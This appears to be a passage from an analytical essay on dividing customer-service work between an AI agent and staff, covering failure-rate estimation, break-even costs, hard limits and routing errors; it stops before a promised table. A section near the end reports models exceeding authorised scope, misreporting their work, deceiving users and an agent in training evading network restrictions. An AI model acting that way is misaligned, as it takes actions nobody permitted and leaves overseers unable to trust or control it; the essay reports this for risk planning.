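The simplest classes to start with are the ones the company already uses. For the shop, these might be order status, address changes, refunds and disputed charges. Agent A fails on 560 of the 3,000 refunds, or 19%. A middling rate like this often means that the class mixes easy and hard tasks. When the shop divides refunds by the number of items, it finds that the agent fails on 3% of refunds for a single item and 50% of refunds for several.

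A decision tree, a standard statistical method, can automate the search. It tries every feature, makes the split that leaves the least variance within groups, and repeats this inside each new group until the groups reach a minimum size. It will also find splits that no person would think of. These are useful when they are real, but some may be chance patterns, so testing becomes more important.

Merging classes simplifies the scheme and gives each class more data. Agent A fails on 1% of order-status requests and 2% of address changes, so the shop could treat them as one class with a failure rate of 1.4%. It might still keep them separate, because a wrong address can send a parcel to a stranger.

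The shop also has to decide which outcomes to check. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about 50 disputed charges, so it is better to check a fixed number from each class, say 200, and weight the classes by their true size when calculating the overall failure rate. Complaints are a poor substitute for checking because they may miss the failures that matter most. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the users considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

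### Testing the scheme on new tasks

If an operator chooses a scheme because it fits past failures, the scheme will look better on those failures than it really is. Some of them fell into one group rather than another by chance, and a search for the best grouping fits these coincidences as well as the real pattern.

The shop's Agent B, which fails on 10% of every kind of request, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the shop checks 1,000 of B's requests, 50 from each of 20 product categories. On average B fails 5 times per category, but by chance the worst category will typically have about 9 failures. The worst three together will have about 25, so 15% of the requests seem to account for a quarter of the failures. If the shop then gives these three categories to people, it will avoid only about 15% of the failures B would otherwise have made the next month.

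The shop in this example searched only one set of 20 categories. If it also tries payment methods, days of the week and combinations of all three, the best grouping will fit the old failures even better but still won't predict new ones.

The remedy is to set aside some tasks before drawing the classes. The shop could draw the classes using requests from January to March, then measure each class's failure rate on April's requests. A split by date is better than a random one because the scheme will have to work on later requests. If a customer wrote five times about one order, all five messages should go on the same side of the split, or the test will contain near-copies of tasks the shop used to draw the classes.

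The shop can also use April as a test only once. If it redraws the classes after seeing April's results, April becomes part of the data it used to draw them, so it needs to test the new classes on May.

### How many tasks each class needs

Suppose an operator wants to claim that an agent fails on less than 3% of a class. If the true failure rate were *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks would be (1 − f)^n. The operator can make the claim with 95% confidence when this chance is at most 5% for *f* = 3%:

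n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

This gives 99 tasks for a rate of 3% and 299 for 1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the rate. Any failure in the sample raises the number:

| Failures in the sample | Tasks needed to claim less than 3% | Tasks needed to claim less than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 | 157 | 473 |
| 2 | 208 | 628 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good agent will often fail a test this small. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing 99 tasks without a failure. If the operator instead decides in advance to check 208 tasks and accept up to two failures, the agent's chance of passing rises to 65%.

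It takes far fewer tasks to show that a class is bad than to show that it is safe. If the agent fails on 10 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 27% to 73%. That range is too wide for planning, but it rules out a rate of 3%. An operator can therefore find the worst classes quickly and spend most of the checking effort on classes that look safe.

These numbers refer to separate tasks, not repeated runs of the same task, because much of what makes a task hard stays the same from run to run. Suppose an agent succeeds in all five runs of each of 20 tasks. If the agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the operator has the evidence of only 20 successes, not 100, and can claim only that the failure rate is below 14%.

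In practice, repeated runs do add a little information. In *CWE-bench*, the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra attempted each of the 250 tasks four times. It succeeded every time on 138 tasks, never on 68, and had mixed results on 44. Based on these counts, the 1,000 attempts estimate its success rate about as precisely as single attempts at 300 separate tasks would.

The benchmark's ten types of flaw contain only 17 to 40 tasks each. The best agent repairs 58% of flaws in trust boundaries and request handling, while GPT-6 Astra repairs 78% of flaws in supply chains and data integrity. These two types have 18 tasks each, so each rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the 20-point gap between them could well be due to chance.

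### Rare classes

Some classes are too small to measure in a reasonable time. Suppose the shop gets 12 refund requests a month for purchases made with a gift card, and Agent A handles all 12 correctly. The shop can claim only that the failure rate is below 22%. Collecting 99 requests would take more than eight months.

The shop could shorten the wait by taking about 144 past gift-card refunds, a year's worth, from its archive and running the agent on them in a copy of its system that moves no real money. Each refund is a separate task, so each counts in full, provided the archive contains everything the agent would have seen at the time.

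If there is no archive, the shop can combine the small class's record with that of a larger class it resembles:

estimate = (failures + k × r) / (n + k)

Here *n* is the number of tasks in the small class, *r* is the failure rate in the larger class, and *k* is how many tasks the larger class's record should count as. If A fails on 3 of 12 gift-card refunds, the raw rate is 25%. If *r*, the failure rate for simple refunds, is 3% and *k* is 20, the estimate is 11%. With 30 failures in 120 requests, the estimate would be 22%, because the small class's own record would outweigh the larger class's. The shop can choose *k* by testing which value best predicts failures in new data.

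Borrowing is risky when the rare class differs in an important way, such as needing a tool that the agent uses nowhere else. People should take those requests until there is evidence that the agent can handle them. One class of 12 requests adds little to their workload, but a hundred such classes would make up 12% of the shop's work. The shop would do better to put them all in one class, "everything else", and measure its failure rate like any other.

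### Evidence on predictability

#### Differences between fields

The procedure can work only if visible features predict failure. The clearest evidence that they do comes from comparing very different kinds of work. In 2025, METR estimated 50% time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, maths contests and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its visual interface.

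The estimates are rough because METR had only overall scores for many benchmarks and had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. The models are also long out of date. But these problems are too small to explain the gap, and METR still says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that horizons on all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. Anyone can tell a spreadsheet task from a maths problem before the work starts, so a company with such varied work can easily divide it into useful classes.

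#### A null result within one field

Differences within a single field are harder to find. In 2026 a researcher looked for them in METR's time-horizon tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment with the same tools an agent would have and marked about 25 features, nearly all as present or absent. These included whether the task resembled the tasks developers train models on, whether the agent could easily check its own score, whether it could easily recover from mistakes and whether the task required new ideas.

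The researcher wanted to explain the variation in success rates that task length does not explain. For each task, he or she compared a model's actual success rate with the rate predicted by the model's time-horizon curve for a task of that length, then averaged the gap across Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. A large gap means a task is harder or easier for AI than its length suggests.

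Almost none of the features predicted the gap. The three that the researcher had named in advance as the most promising had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect pointed in the wrong direction. In a wider set of features, only one had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures. That feature was whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. The analysis corrected strictly for testing many features at once, but few would have been significant without the correction.

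The researcher still thinks that AI ability varies a lot between kinds of task, and offers several explanations for the result:

- The tasks may be too similar, since all of them are software tasks that a program can grade.
- GPT-5.4's marks may be inaccurate, and a yes-or-no mark loses detail.
- The scores contain errors. For example, a model that cheats gets zero, even on a task it could have solved honestly.
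- The human completion times are imperfect, and so is the fitted curve.
- Several features may matter at once and interact in complicated ways.

Some of these have independent support. METR (2026) notes that every task in its suite is self-contained and that none involves a conversation with a person, so the suite can't be used to test whether such features matter. In a later post, METR (2026) adds that its results are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models reach the limits of the suite, and the gaps depend on the same fitted curves.

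Task length and task type also overlap. *How to game the METR plot* observes that most of the tasks lasting between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity or machine learning exercises. An analysis that first controls for length may therefore also remove part of the effect of type.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. The null result shows that the 25 features didn't capture much of that variation.

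#### Predicting failures on coding tasks

Ge and colleagues had more success with a method from educational testing called *item response theory*. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is two points higher, it is 88%. A statistician can estimate the abilities and difficulties together from a record of who got which questions right. Here the test-takers are agents and the questions are tasks. METR's success curve is a special case in which a task's difficulty depends only on the logarithm of its length.

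The method alone can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted, so Ge and colleagues added a linear regression that predicts difficulty from the task's features. They then use the predicted difficulty and an agent's known ability to estimate the agent's chance of success. They also split ability into one part for the model and one for the scaffold, which lets them predict results for new pairings of the two.

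They used public results from four coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro consist of problems from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers work at the command line, and GSO requires the agent to make a program faster. For each task, language models graded 15 features, some drawn from the task statement and others from the existing code, the tests or a correct solution. The researchers repeatedly fitted the method to four-fifths of the tasks and predicted results on the remaining fifth.

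They scored the predicted probabilities, rather than an agent's stated confidence, by AUC, another name for discrimination. The baseline in the table uses only each agent's average success rate. As an upper limit, the last column gives the score of a model fitted to all the results, including those it is supposed to predict.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Task statement only | All features | Upper limit |
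|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

The full set of features beats the baseline on every benchmark, by between 0.06 and 0.13. However, most of the extra information comes from the correct solution, which isn't available to a router when a task arrives. The task statement alone gives a gain of about 0.06 or 0.07 on three benchmarks and no gain on GSO. Information about the existing code, which a company could collect before work starts, adds at most another 0.02.

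The scores also look higher than they would for a company with a single agent. The baseline uses no information about individual tasks, but it scores well above 0.5 because AUC here compares successes and failures across strong and weak agents. Suppose one agent solves 80% of tasks and another solves 20%. Always giving the strong agent the higher predicted chance of success yields an AUC of 0.80. With only one agent, the same baseline would score 0.5. The gain over the baseline shows that task features help predict success, but the table doesn't show how well they separate one agent's successes from its failures.

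The results may also still be somewhat too optimistic. Ge and colleagues chose their standard 15 features by hand, using a different random division of the tasks from the one in the final test. This reduces the problem described above but doesn't remove it, because both divisions contain the same tasks.

When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted a fourth, their best AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro, against a baseline of 0.571, and 0.743 on GSO, against 0.637. They call such predictions a coarse first estimate. A company that uses a scheme built on somebody else's tasks should probably treat it the same way.

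The method also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. *CWE-bench* gives some reason to doubt this. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar overall success rates, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Claude solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude never did. Some of this difference is chance, since each had only four attempts. But an operator with enough results from its own agent should rely on those more than on a general difficulty score.

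A task's features are the same on every run, so they can't distinguish a successful run of that task from a failed one. Systems that monitor an agent while it works might be able to, but their published accuracy can be misleading. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a monitor may partly be recognising hard tasks, and examines how well it can still tell failed runs from successful ones when the task and model are the same.

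#### Whether the results conflict

The null result and the coding predictions mostly concern different questions. The null result comes from testing what each feature adds, one at a time, once length is known. Ge and colleagues combine 15 features and compare them with a baseline that ignores length, so their predictor can beat the baseline just by recognising long tasks. Several of its features, such as how much of the code a task involves, probably reflect length. Ge and colleagues also cite earlier work in which difficulty rose with the logarithm of the time people needed.

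An operator with no routing rule can use a feature that predicts failure even if it does so only because it correlates with task length. An operator who already sends long coding tasks to people should expect less improvement from adding more features, at least until someone finds better ones.

The two results are still in some tension, because both projects graded how unusual a task is and how hard its result is to check, but only one found useful predictions. This would be fairly easy to investigate further, since OpenAI has collected estimates of how long an engineer would need for the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Adding these estimates to the regression would show how much the other features predict beyond task length.

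## Deciding which classes go to people

Once a company has a failure rate for each task class, it can compare what the class costs with the agent and with people. Let *f* be the agent's failure rate in the class and *q* the failure rate of people on the same tasks. Handling a task costs *a* with the agent and *h* with a person, and *e* is the cost of a failure that nobody catches in time. The average cost of a task is then a + f·e with the agent and h + q·e with a person. People are cheaper when h + q·e is less than a + f·e, which rearranges to:

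f > q + (h − a)/e

The right-hand side is the *break-even failure rate*. A class should go to people only if the agent fails more often than they do, by a margin large enough to justify their extra time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold is the special case in which people never fail and the agent's work is free.

### The shop's calculation

Suppose that a request costs the online shop $8 when an employee handles it and $0.50 when the agent does. An uncaught failure costs $40 on average, and staff fail on 5% of requests. The break-even failure rate is 5% + 7.50/40, or 23.75%. For Agent A, whose failures are mostly in two classes, the costs are as follows:

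| Task class | Requests | A fails on | Cost per request with A | Cost per request with staff | Monthly saving from using staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 4,000 | 1% | $0.90 | $10 | −$36,400 |
| Address change | 2,500 | 2% | $1.30 | $10 | −$21,750 |
| Simple refund | 2,000 | 3% | $1.70 | $10 | −$16,600 |
| Multi-item refund | 1,000 | 50% | $20.50 | $10 | $10,500 |
| Disputed charge | 500 | 70% | $28.50 | $10 | $9,250 |

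If Agent A handles every request, the shop pays $45,000 a month, of which $40,000 is the cost of failures. If staff handle every request, it pays $100,000. Giving staff only the multi-item refunds and disputed charges lowers the total to $25,250.

Agent B, which fails on 10% of requests in every class, also costs $45,000 alone. But giving the same two classes to staff raises the total to $53,250, because each of those 1,500 requests costs $10 with staff instead of $4.50 with B. As long as *e* and the staff's failure rate are the same in every class, no value of *e* makes it worthwhile to split the work between B and staff. B should do all of it if a failure costs less than $150, and people should if it costs more.

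The shop probably doesn't know what a failure costs it. The $40 figure has to cover wrong refunds, repeated contacts and lost customers, and the cost of lost customers is mostly guesswork. With Agent A, however, the decision hardly depends on the exact figure. Staff are cheaper for both hard classes whenever a failure costs more than about $17. In the three easy classes, A fails less often than staff do, so A is cheaper there whatever a failure costs.

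The cost of a failure can also differ between classes, or between people and the agent. A wrong answer about a delivery date costs less than a parcel sent to a stranger. If an agent's typical failure is a wrong payment and an employee's is a late reply, the shop should use a separate cost for each, and the condition becomes f·e_agent > q·e_person + (h − a). The Princeton tests give some reason to do this, since newer models broke rules much less often than older ones, but their violations were only slightly less severe.

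### When people find the same tasks hard

The assumption that staff fail on only 5% of requests in every class is generous. Multi-item refunds may be hard for the agent because the shop's policy on them is complicated, and employees have to apply the same policy. If staff fail on 35% of requests in the two hard classes, the break-even rate there rises to 53.75%. Disputed charges still go to people because the agent fails on 70% of them, but multi-item refunds, where it fails on 50%, now stay with the agent.

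Staff still handle multi-item refunds better than the agent, by 15 percentage points. At $40 per failure, that saves $6 per request, but the employee's time costs an extra $7.50. If only the disputed charges go to staff, the monthly total is $41,750, and the fallback saves $3,250 instead of $19,750, even though A's failures are as concentrated as before.

Using more expensive people may lower the total cost. If specialists cost $15 per request and fail on 10% of the hard ones, a hard request costs $19 with them, including the cost of failures. It costs $22 with ordinary staff and $20.50 or $28.50 with the agent, depending on the class. Both classes would then go to specialists, and the total would fall to $38,750.

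The table below shows how the break-even rate depends on the cost of a failure and on how often people fail.

| Cost of an uncaught failure | Break-even if people fail on 5% | Break-even if people fail on 35% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80% | never |
| $20 | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| $40 | 23.75% | 53.75% |
| $100 | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| $400 | 6.9% | 36.9% |

The break-even rate never drops below the failure rate of people, however expensive failures become. High stakes are therefore a reason to prefer a person only where the person fails less often or less badly than the agent.

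Human error is easy to leave out of the calculation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, for example, define the right answer as the human's preference, so in their model a person who receives a task is right by definition. That works for a question such as which film somebody would enjoy more, but it works poorly for a disputed charge, where the employee may misread the evidence.

To measure human error, the shop could give staff a random sample of requests from each hard class and let the agent attempt the same requests in a test copy of the system. A checker would then judge both sets of results without knowing which came from the agent. Existing records of the staff's work are a poor substitute if staff have received only the requests the agent gave up on, because these are probably harder than the rest of the class.

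With 200 requests per class, the difference between the two failure rates has a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points. That is too imprecise to tell whether staff are 15 points better at multi-item refunds, which wouldn't justify using them, or 19 points better, which barely would. The choice matters little when a class is this close to break-even. A wrong decision about multi-item refunds costs $1.50 per request, or $1,500 a month.

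### Costs that are easily left out

The $8 for an employee's time may cover only the work itself. An employee who takes over a request also has to read the customer's messages, look up the order and perhaps ask for details the customer has already given. When a failure costs $40, each extra dollar per request raises the break-even rate by 2.5 points. If this extra work costs $2, the rate rises from 23.75% to 28.75%.

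Delay also costs money. The agent replies within a minute, but a request sent to staff may wait for hours, and some customers will write again or cancel the order in the meantime. If this costs $3 per request on average, the break-even failure rate rises to 36.25%. Both hard classes in the example are still well above that, but a class with a 30% failure rate would now go to the agent instead of to people.

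Checking the agent's work can be an alternative to handing over the class. Suppose an employee can check a finished multi-item refund for $2 before any money moves, and staff redo the ones the agent got wrong. If the checker catches every failure and staff fail on 5% of the refunds they redo, a refund costs $7.50 on average, less than the $10 for giving it to staff from the start. Checking saves money only if the checker catches at least five failures in six. For disputed charges the figure is about 98%, because the agent gets so many of them wrong. Checking order-status replies never saves money, because the check costs more than the failures.

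Running two processes adds fixed costs. The shop needs tools and training for the staff, and it has to update both the staff handbook and the agent's instructions whenever its refund policy changes. The shop should compare these costs with the total saving from the fallback, rather than include them in the break-even rate of any single class. If they come to $5,000 a month, they take about a quarter of the $19,750 that Agent A's fallback saves when staff are good at the hard classes. When staff fail on 35% of those classes, the fallback saves only $3,250, so the shop would do better to leave everything with the agent.

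Unnoticed failures make the agent look more reliable than it is. If the agent fails on 30% of a class but a third of those failures are never recorded, the shop records a failure rate of 20% and leaves the class with the agent. Each request then costs $12.50 instead of $10. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, at the optimal threshold, the expected cost rises with any systematic bias in the estimated chance of success, in either direction. The staff's unnoticed failures bias the comparison the other way, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

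### Rare and severe failures

The break-even rule uses averages, which are a poor guide to failures that are very rare and very harmful. Suppose that once in 10,000 address changes, the agent shows one customer's account to another, and that each leak costs the shop $50,000. The leaks add $5 to the agent's average cost per address change, raising it from $1.30 to $6.30. This is still below the $10 for staff, so the rule leaves address changes with the agent.

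But the shop can't know that the leak rate is one in 10,000. After a month of 2,500 address changes without a leak, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.12%. Leaks could therefore add anywhere from nothing to $60 to the average cost of a request, and the decision depends on a difference of less than $9. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 address changes without a leak, which would take a year.

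The alternative is a hard limit, which sets in advance how often a particular failure may happen, regardless of savings elsewhere. Rabanser and colleagues take this approach in their reliability scores, treating any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. They leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. However, their safety score is itself an average, which multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one with a low-severity violation in 4%, so a company that wants a limit on catastrophes has to count them separately.

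Aviation has long used such limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that rate by counting errors, since it would take about three billion error-free flight hours. Engineers model how a system can fail and argue from its design. They have much less basis for such an argument with a language model, so a company will usually find it easier to make a severe failure impossible than to show that it is rare. If the agent that changes addresses can open only the account of the customer it is talking to, the shop no longer has to estimate how often it would open someone else's.

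AI developers have also set limits in advance, based on what a model can do rather than how often it fails. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), one way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI's rules then require safeguards even during development, and they call for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, regardless of the model's commercial value. OpenAI first applied the designation to GPT-6 Astra, on 1 September 2026. It released that model, and later the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, with protections in place, so the limit sets conditions on a release but doesn't forbid it.

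### Actions outside the authorised scope

An agent exceeds its authorised scope when it takes an action nobody permitted. For example, a customer asks where a parcel is, and the agent issues a refund. Selective fallback prevents few such actions, because they can occur in any class. If the shop's agent oversteps once in 1,000 requests in every class, that makes 10 cases a month. Giving the two hard classes to staff prevents 1.5 of these on average and leaves 8.5.

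An agent may overstep mostly on hard tasks, when it can't finish the work by permitted means. If so, routing hard classes to people would help more, though it would miss tasks in easy classes that become hard without warning. For example, when the courier's tracking service is down, the agent has no permitted way to answer a simple question about a parcel, and the router has already left the question with it.

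OpenAI treated staying within scope as a condition of release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within scope and authorisation and on reporting its work to users. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also showed more deception than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had and hadn't done.

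In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain credits GPT-6.1 Astra with less "model laziness", meaning it was less likely to stop short when a task became difficult. She describes a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and having it persist through obstacles. A company that looked only at completed tasks might well have preferred GPT-6.1 Astra to the model before it.

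Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain told the *Journal* the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the newspaper didn't say which. The news reports don't give the scores or OpenAI's threshold. They also don't say whether the violations were more common in some kinds of task, which a company considering selective fallback would most want to know.

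Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest that it may be hard to find out which classes of task an agent fails at. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their scope, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, Fast Company Middle East reports. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found the opposite order in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some tests the model carried on even though its instructions explicitly ruled out anything not listed.

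The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Neither percentage therefore estimates the rate a customer would see. But someone with only OpenAI's result would have put the risk close to zero, when the rate on a different set of tasks was nearly one in three. A company can't infer much about untested classes from a low rate of overstepping in the classes it has tested.

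Monitoring can shorten a violation without preventing it. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent with permission to pay refunds could do a lot of damage during a delay that long.

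Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the problems and keep the same base model for later versions. Nearly two months after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, so OpenAI apparently accepts some decline on individual measures. If a company counts failures from the agent's reports, these omissions also make the recorded failure rate too low in any class where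 they occur.

### Average costs or hard limits

Hard limits can waste money and even do harm. Suppose the shop fears leaks so much that it gives all address changes to staff, which costs an extra $21,750 a month. If the agent would have leaked one account in 10,000 and staff never leak any, the shop prevents one leak every four months, spending $87,000 each time to avoid a $50,000 loss. Staff also get 5% of address changes wrong, compared with 2% for the agent, so another 75 customers a month have the wrong address on file. An average-cost rule shows these effects, while a limit chosen out of alarm hides them. The rule can also include severity by raising *e* for the classes where failures are worse.

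One reason to set limits is that the calculation above needs a leak rate that the shop won't know for a year. Another is that the $50,000 covers only the shop's own cost, not the harm to a customer whose new address reaches a violent former partner. Some losses are also too large for a company to survive, so it can't average them over later months.

A further reason is that a fault in an agent can affect every request until somebody notices, whereas staff make different mistakes on different days. A leak rate of one in 10,000 might mean one leak every four months, or a dozen in one afternoon after four years without any. The average cost is the same in both cases, but a shop can plan only for the steady leaks.

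These arguments seem strongest for a short list of failures that a company can name beforehand, and weak for ordinary mistakes, where setting a limit only replaces a price with a guess. The shop could begin with its list and, where possible, remove the agent's ability to cause those failures. For example, an agent that answers questions about orders needs to read the order system but not change it. If the agent can't do its job without a dangerous permission, people keep handling that class until there is enough evidence that the agent meets the limit, provided that people meet it themselves. If they don't, the shop has to change the procedure, for instance by requiring a second approval. The shop then uses the break-even rule to divide the remaining classes between people and the agent.

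Such limits can be fairly cheap when they depend on features the router can detect. Suppose the shop bars the agent from paying refunds above $200, and 5% of simple refunds are larger than that. Staff then handle 100 more requests a month. Each costs $8.30 more than it would with Agent A, so the limit costs $830 a month.

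## Routing each task and the cost of routing errors

The savings calculated for the shop assume that the router sends every request to the right place. A real router makes two kinds of mistake. A *miss* leaves a request from a failing class with the agent, and a *false alarm* sends staff a request that the agent would normally handle well. How often each happens depends largely on the information the router has when it decides.

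### Routers that decide before the work starts

A fixed rule uses fields already in the request, such as the topic a customer picked from a menu, the number of items in the order or the size of the refund. It applies as soon as the request arrives, takes almost no computation, and anyone can read it to see why a request went to staff. It fails when a field is empty or wrong. A customer whose parcel arrived with two items missing may well pick "Where is my order?" from the menu, and a rule that relies on the menu will then leave a multi-item refund with the agent.

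A trained classifier also routes each request on arrival, but it can use the customer's own words. It is trained on past requests that staff have sorted by hand, and it estimates the probability that a new request belongs to each class. It could recognise the complaint about missing items whatever the customer picked from the menu. It tends to fail on requests unlike its training examples, such as questions about a new product, and it is often hard to find out why it made a particular mistake.

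A classifier that keeps learning from live results may also never correct an early mistake. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study a router that must choose an expert before seeing the expert's answer and that sees only the answers it requests. A few bad early results can lead it to stop choosing an expert who would have proved useful, and it then gets no new answers from that expert that could correct the error. Similarly, once the shop's classifier sends every disputed charge to staff, it learns nothing more about how the agent would handle such charges.

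A person routing requests can read the message, look up the order and ask the customer a question before deciding, but this is slower and costs more, and people also make mistakes. The best large-scale evidence comes from hospitals, where triage nurses use vital signs and their own judgement to give each patient one of five levels of urgency. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (2023), Sax, Warton and colleagues examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. They estimate that nurses rated 28.9% of cases too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough, and that triage identified only 66% of critically ill patients. The rate of underrating varied threefold between hospitals. The researchers judged each rating by the care the patient later needed, which nurses could not have known for certain when the patient arrived, so some errors were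 probably unavoidable.

#### Requests that are hard to place

All three routers depend on how the customer describes the problem. Cloud computing companies, which have to assign technical faults to the right team, have long struggled with this. *TSGuard* (2025) observes that their handling of a fault depends heavily on the quality of the first description. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other services. They link the higher share to the many incidents that had to move from one team to another. A cloud service may have hundreds or thousands of teams to choose from, according to *DeepTriage* (2020). The shop has only two destinations, so its mistakes are easier to correct.

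The shop can avoid many of these errors by routing on its own records instead of what the customer says. The order database shows how many items were in a parcel, and a notice from the card company shows that a customer has disputed a charge. Records also help when customers misdescribe a request on purpose. If customers learn that choosing "disputed charge" is the quickest way to reach a person, those with other questions will choose it too.

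Some requests belong to two classes. A customer might ask where one parcel is and dispute the charge for another. A classifier that picks a single label may choose order status because most of the message is about the delivery. Estimating a separate probability for each class is safer, with the request going to staff if any part of it belongs to a failing class. Agent A would get both parts of this request right only about 30% of the time. The shop could also split the request and let the agent answer the delivery question, as long as the two parts don't concern the same order. Otherwise the agent might send a replacement for an item that an employee is refunding.

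Other requests change class during the work. For example, a customer asks to return a jumper, then mentions in her fourth message that she wants to return two other things from the same order. That information wasn't available at the start, but the shop can apply its rule again whenever the relevant facts change, and always before the agent pays out money. This doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own difficulty.

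### The cost of misses and false alarms

Suppose the shop uses a classifier that catches 80% of the multi-item refunds and disputed charges, the two classes Agent A fails at, and wrongly diverts 5% of the other requests. It misses 300 of the 1,500 requests in those two classes and sends staff 425 of the 8,500 easier ones.

If the misses are spread evenly, 200 are multi-item refunds and 100 are disputed charges. Leaving a multi-item refund with the agent costs $10.50 more than giving it to staff, and leaving a disputed charge costs $18.50 more, so the average miss costs $13.17. A false alarm sends an easy request to staff, which costs $8.79 more than leaving it with the agent, on average across the three easy classes.

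| Routing error | Number per month | Average extra cost | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 300 | $13.17 | $3,950 |
| False alarm | 425 | $8.79 | $3,740 |
| Total | 725 | | $7,690 |

The shop's monthly cost rises from $25,250 to about $32,940, so routing errors lose about $7,690 of the $19,750 that perfect routing would save. The agent's selective risk rises from 1.8% to 3.7%, and about a quarter of the 1,625 requests that reach staff are false alarms.

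These two costs also determine the classifier's threshold. If a request has probability *p* of belonging to a failing class, sending it to staff saves $13.17 with probability *p* and wastes $8.79 with probability 1 − *p*. The shop should send it when *p* is above 8.79/(8.79 + 13.17), or 40%. At that probability, the agent's expected failure rate is 23.75%, which is the break-even rate from the shop's cost calculation.

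A person who sorted every request perfectly would save the shop the $7,690, but this would be worthwhile only if the sorting cost less than $0.77 per request. That probably pays for less than two minutes of an employee's time, so it makes more sense to have a person sort only the requests that the classifier labels with low confidence.

#### When failing classes are rarer

The balance changes when fewer requests belong to failing classes. Let π be the share of requests in failing classes, *s* the share of them that the router catches and *d* the share of other requests that it wrongly diverts. Compared with leaving everything to the agent, the average saving per request is:

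saving = π × s × $13.17 − (1 − π) × d × $8.79

As π falls, there are fewer failing-class requests to catch and slightly more false alarms. The next table compares the shop's classifier with a stricter setting that catches 60% of failing-class requests but wrongly diverts only 1% of the others. It assumes 10,000 requests a month and an unchanged mix within the hard and easy classes.

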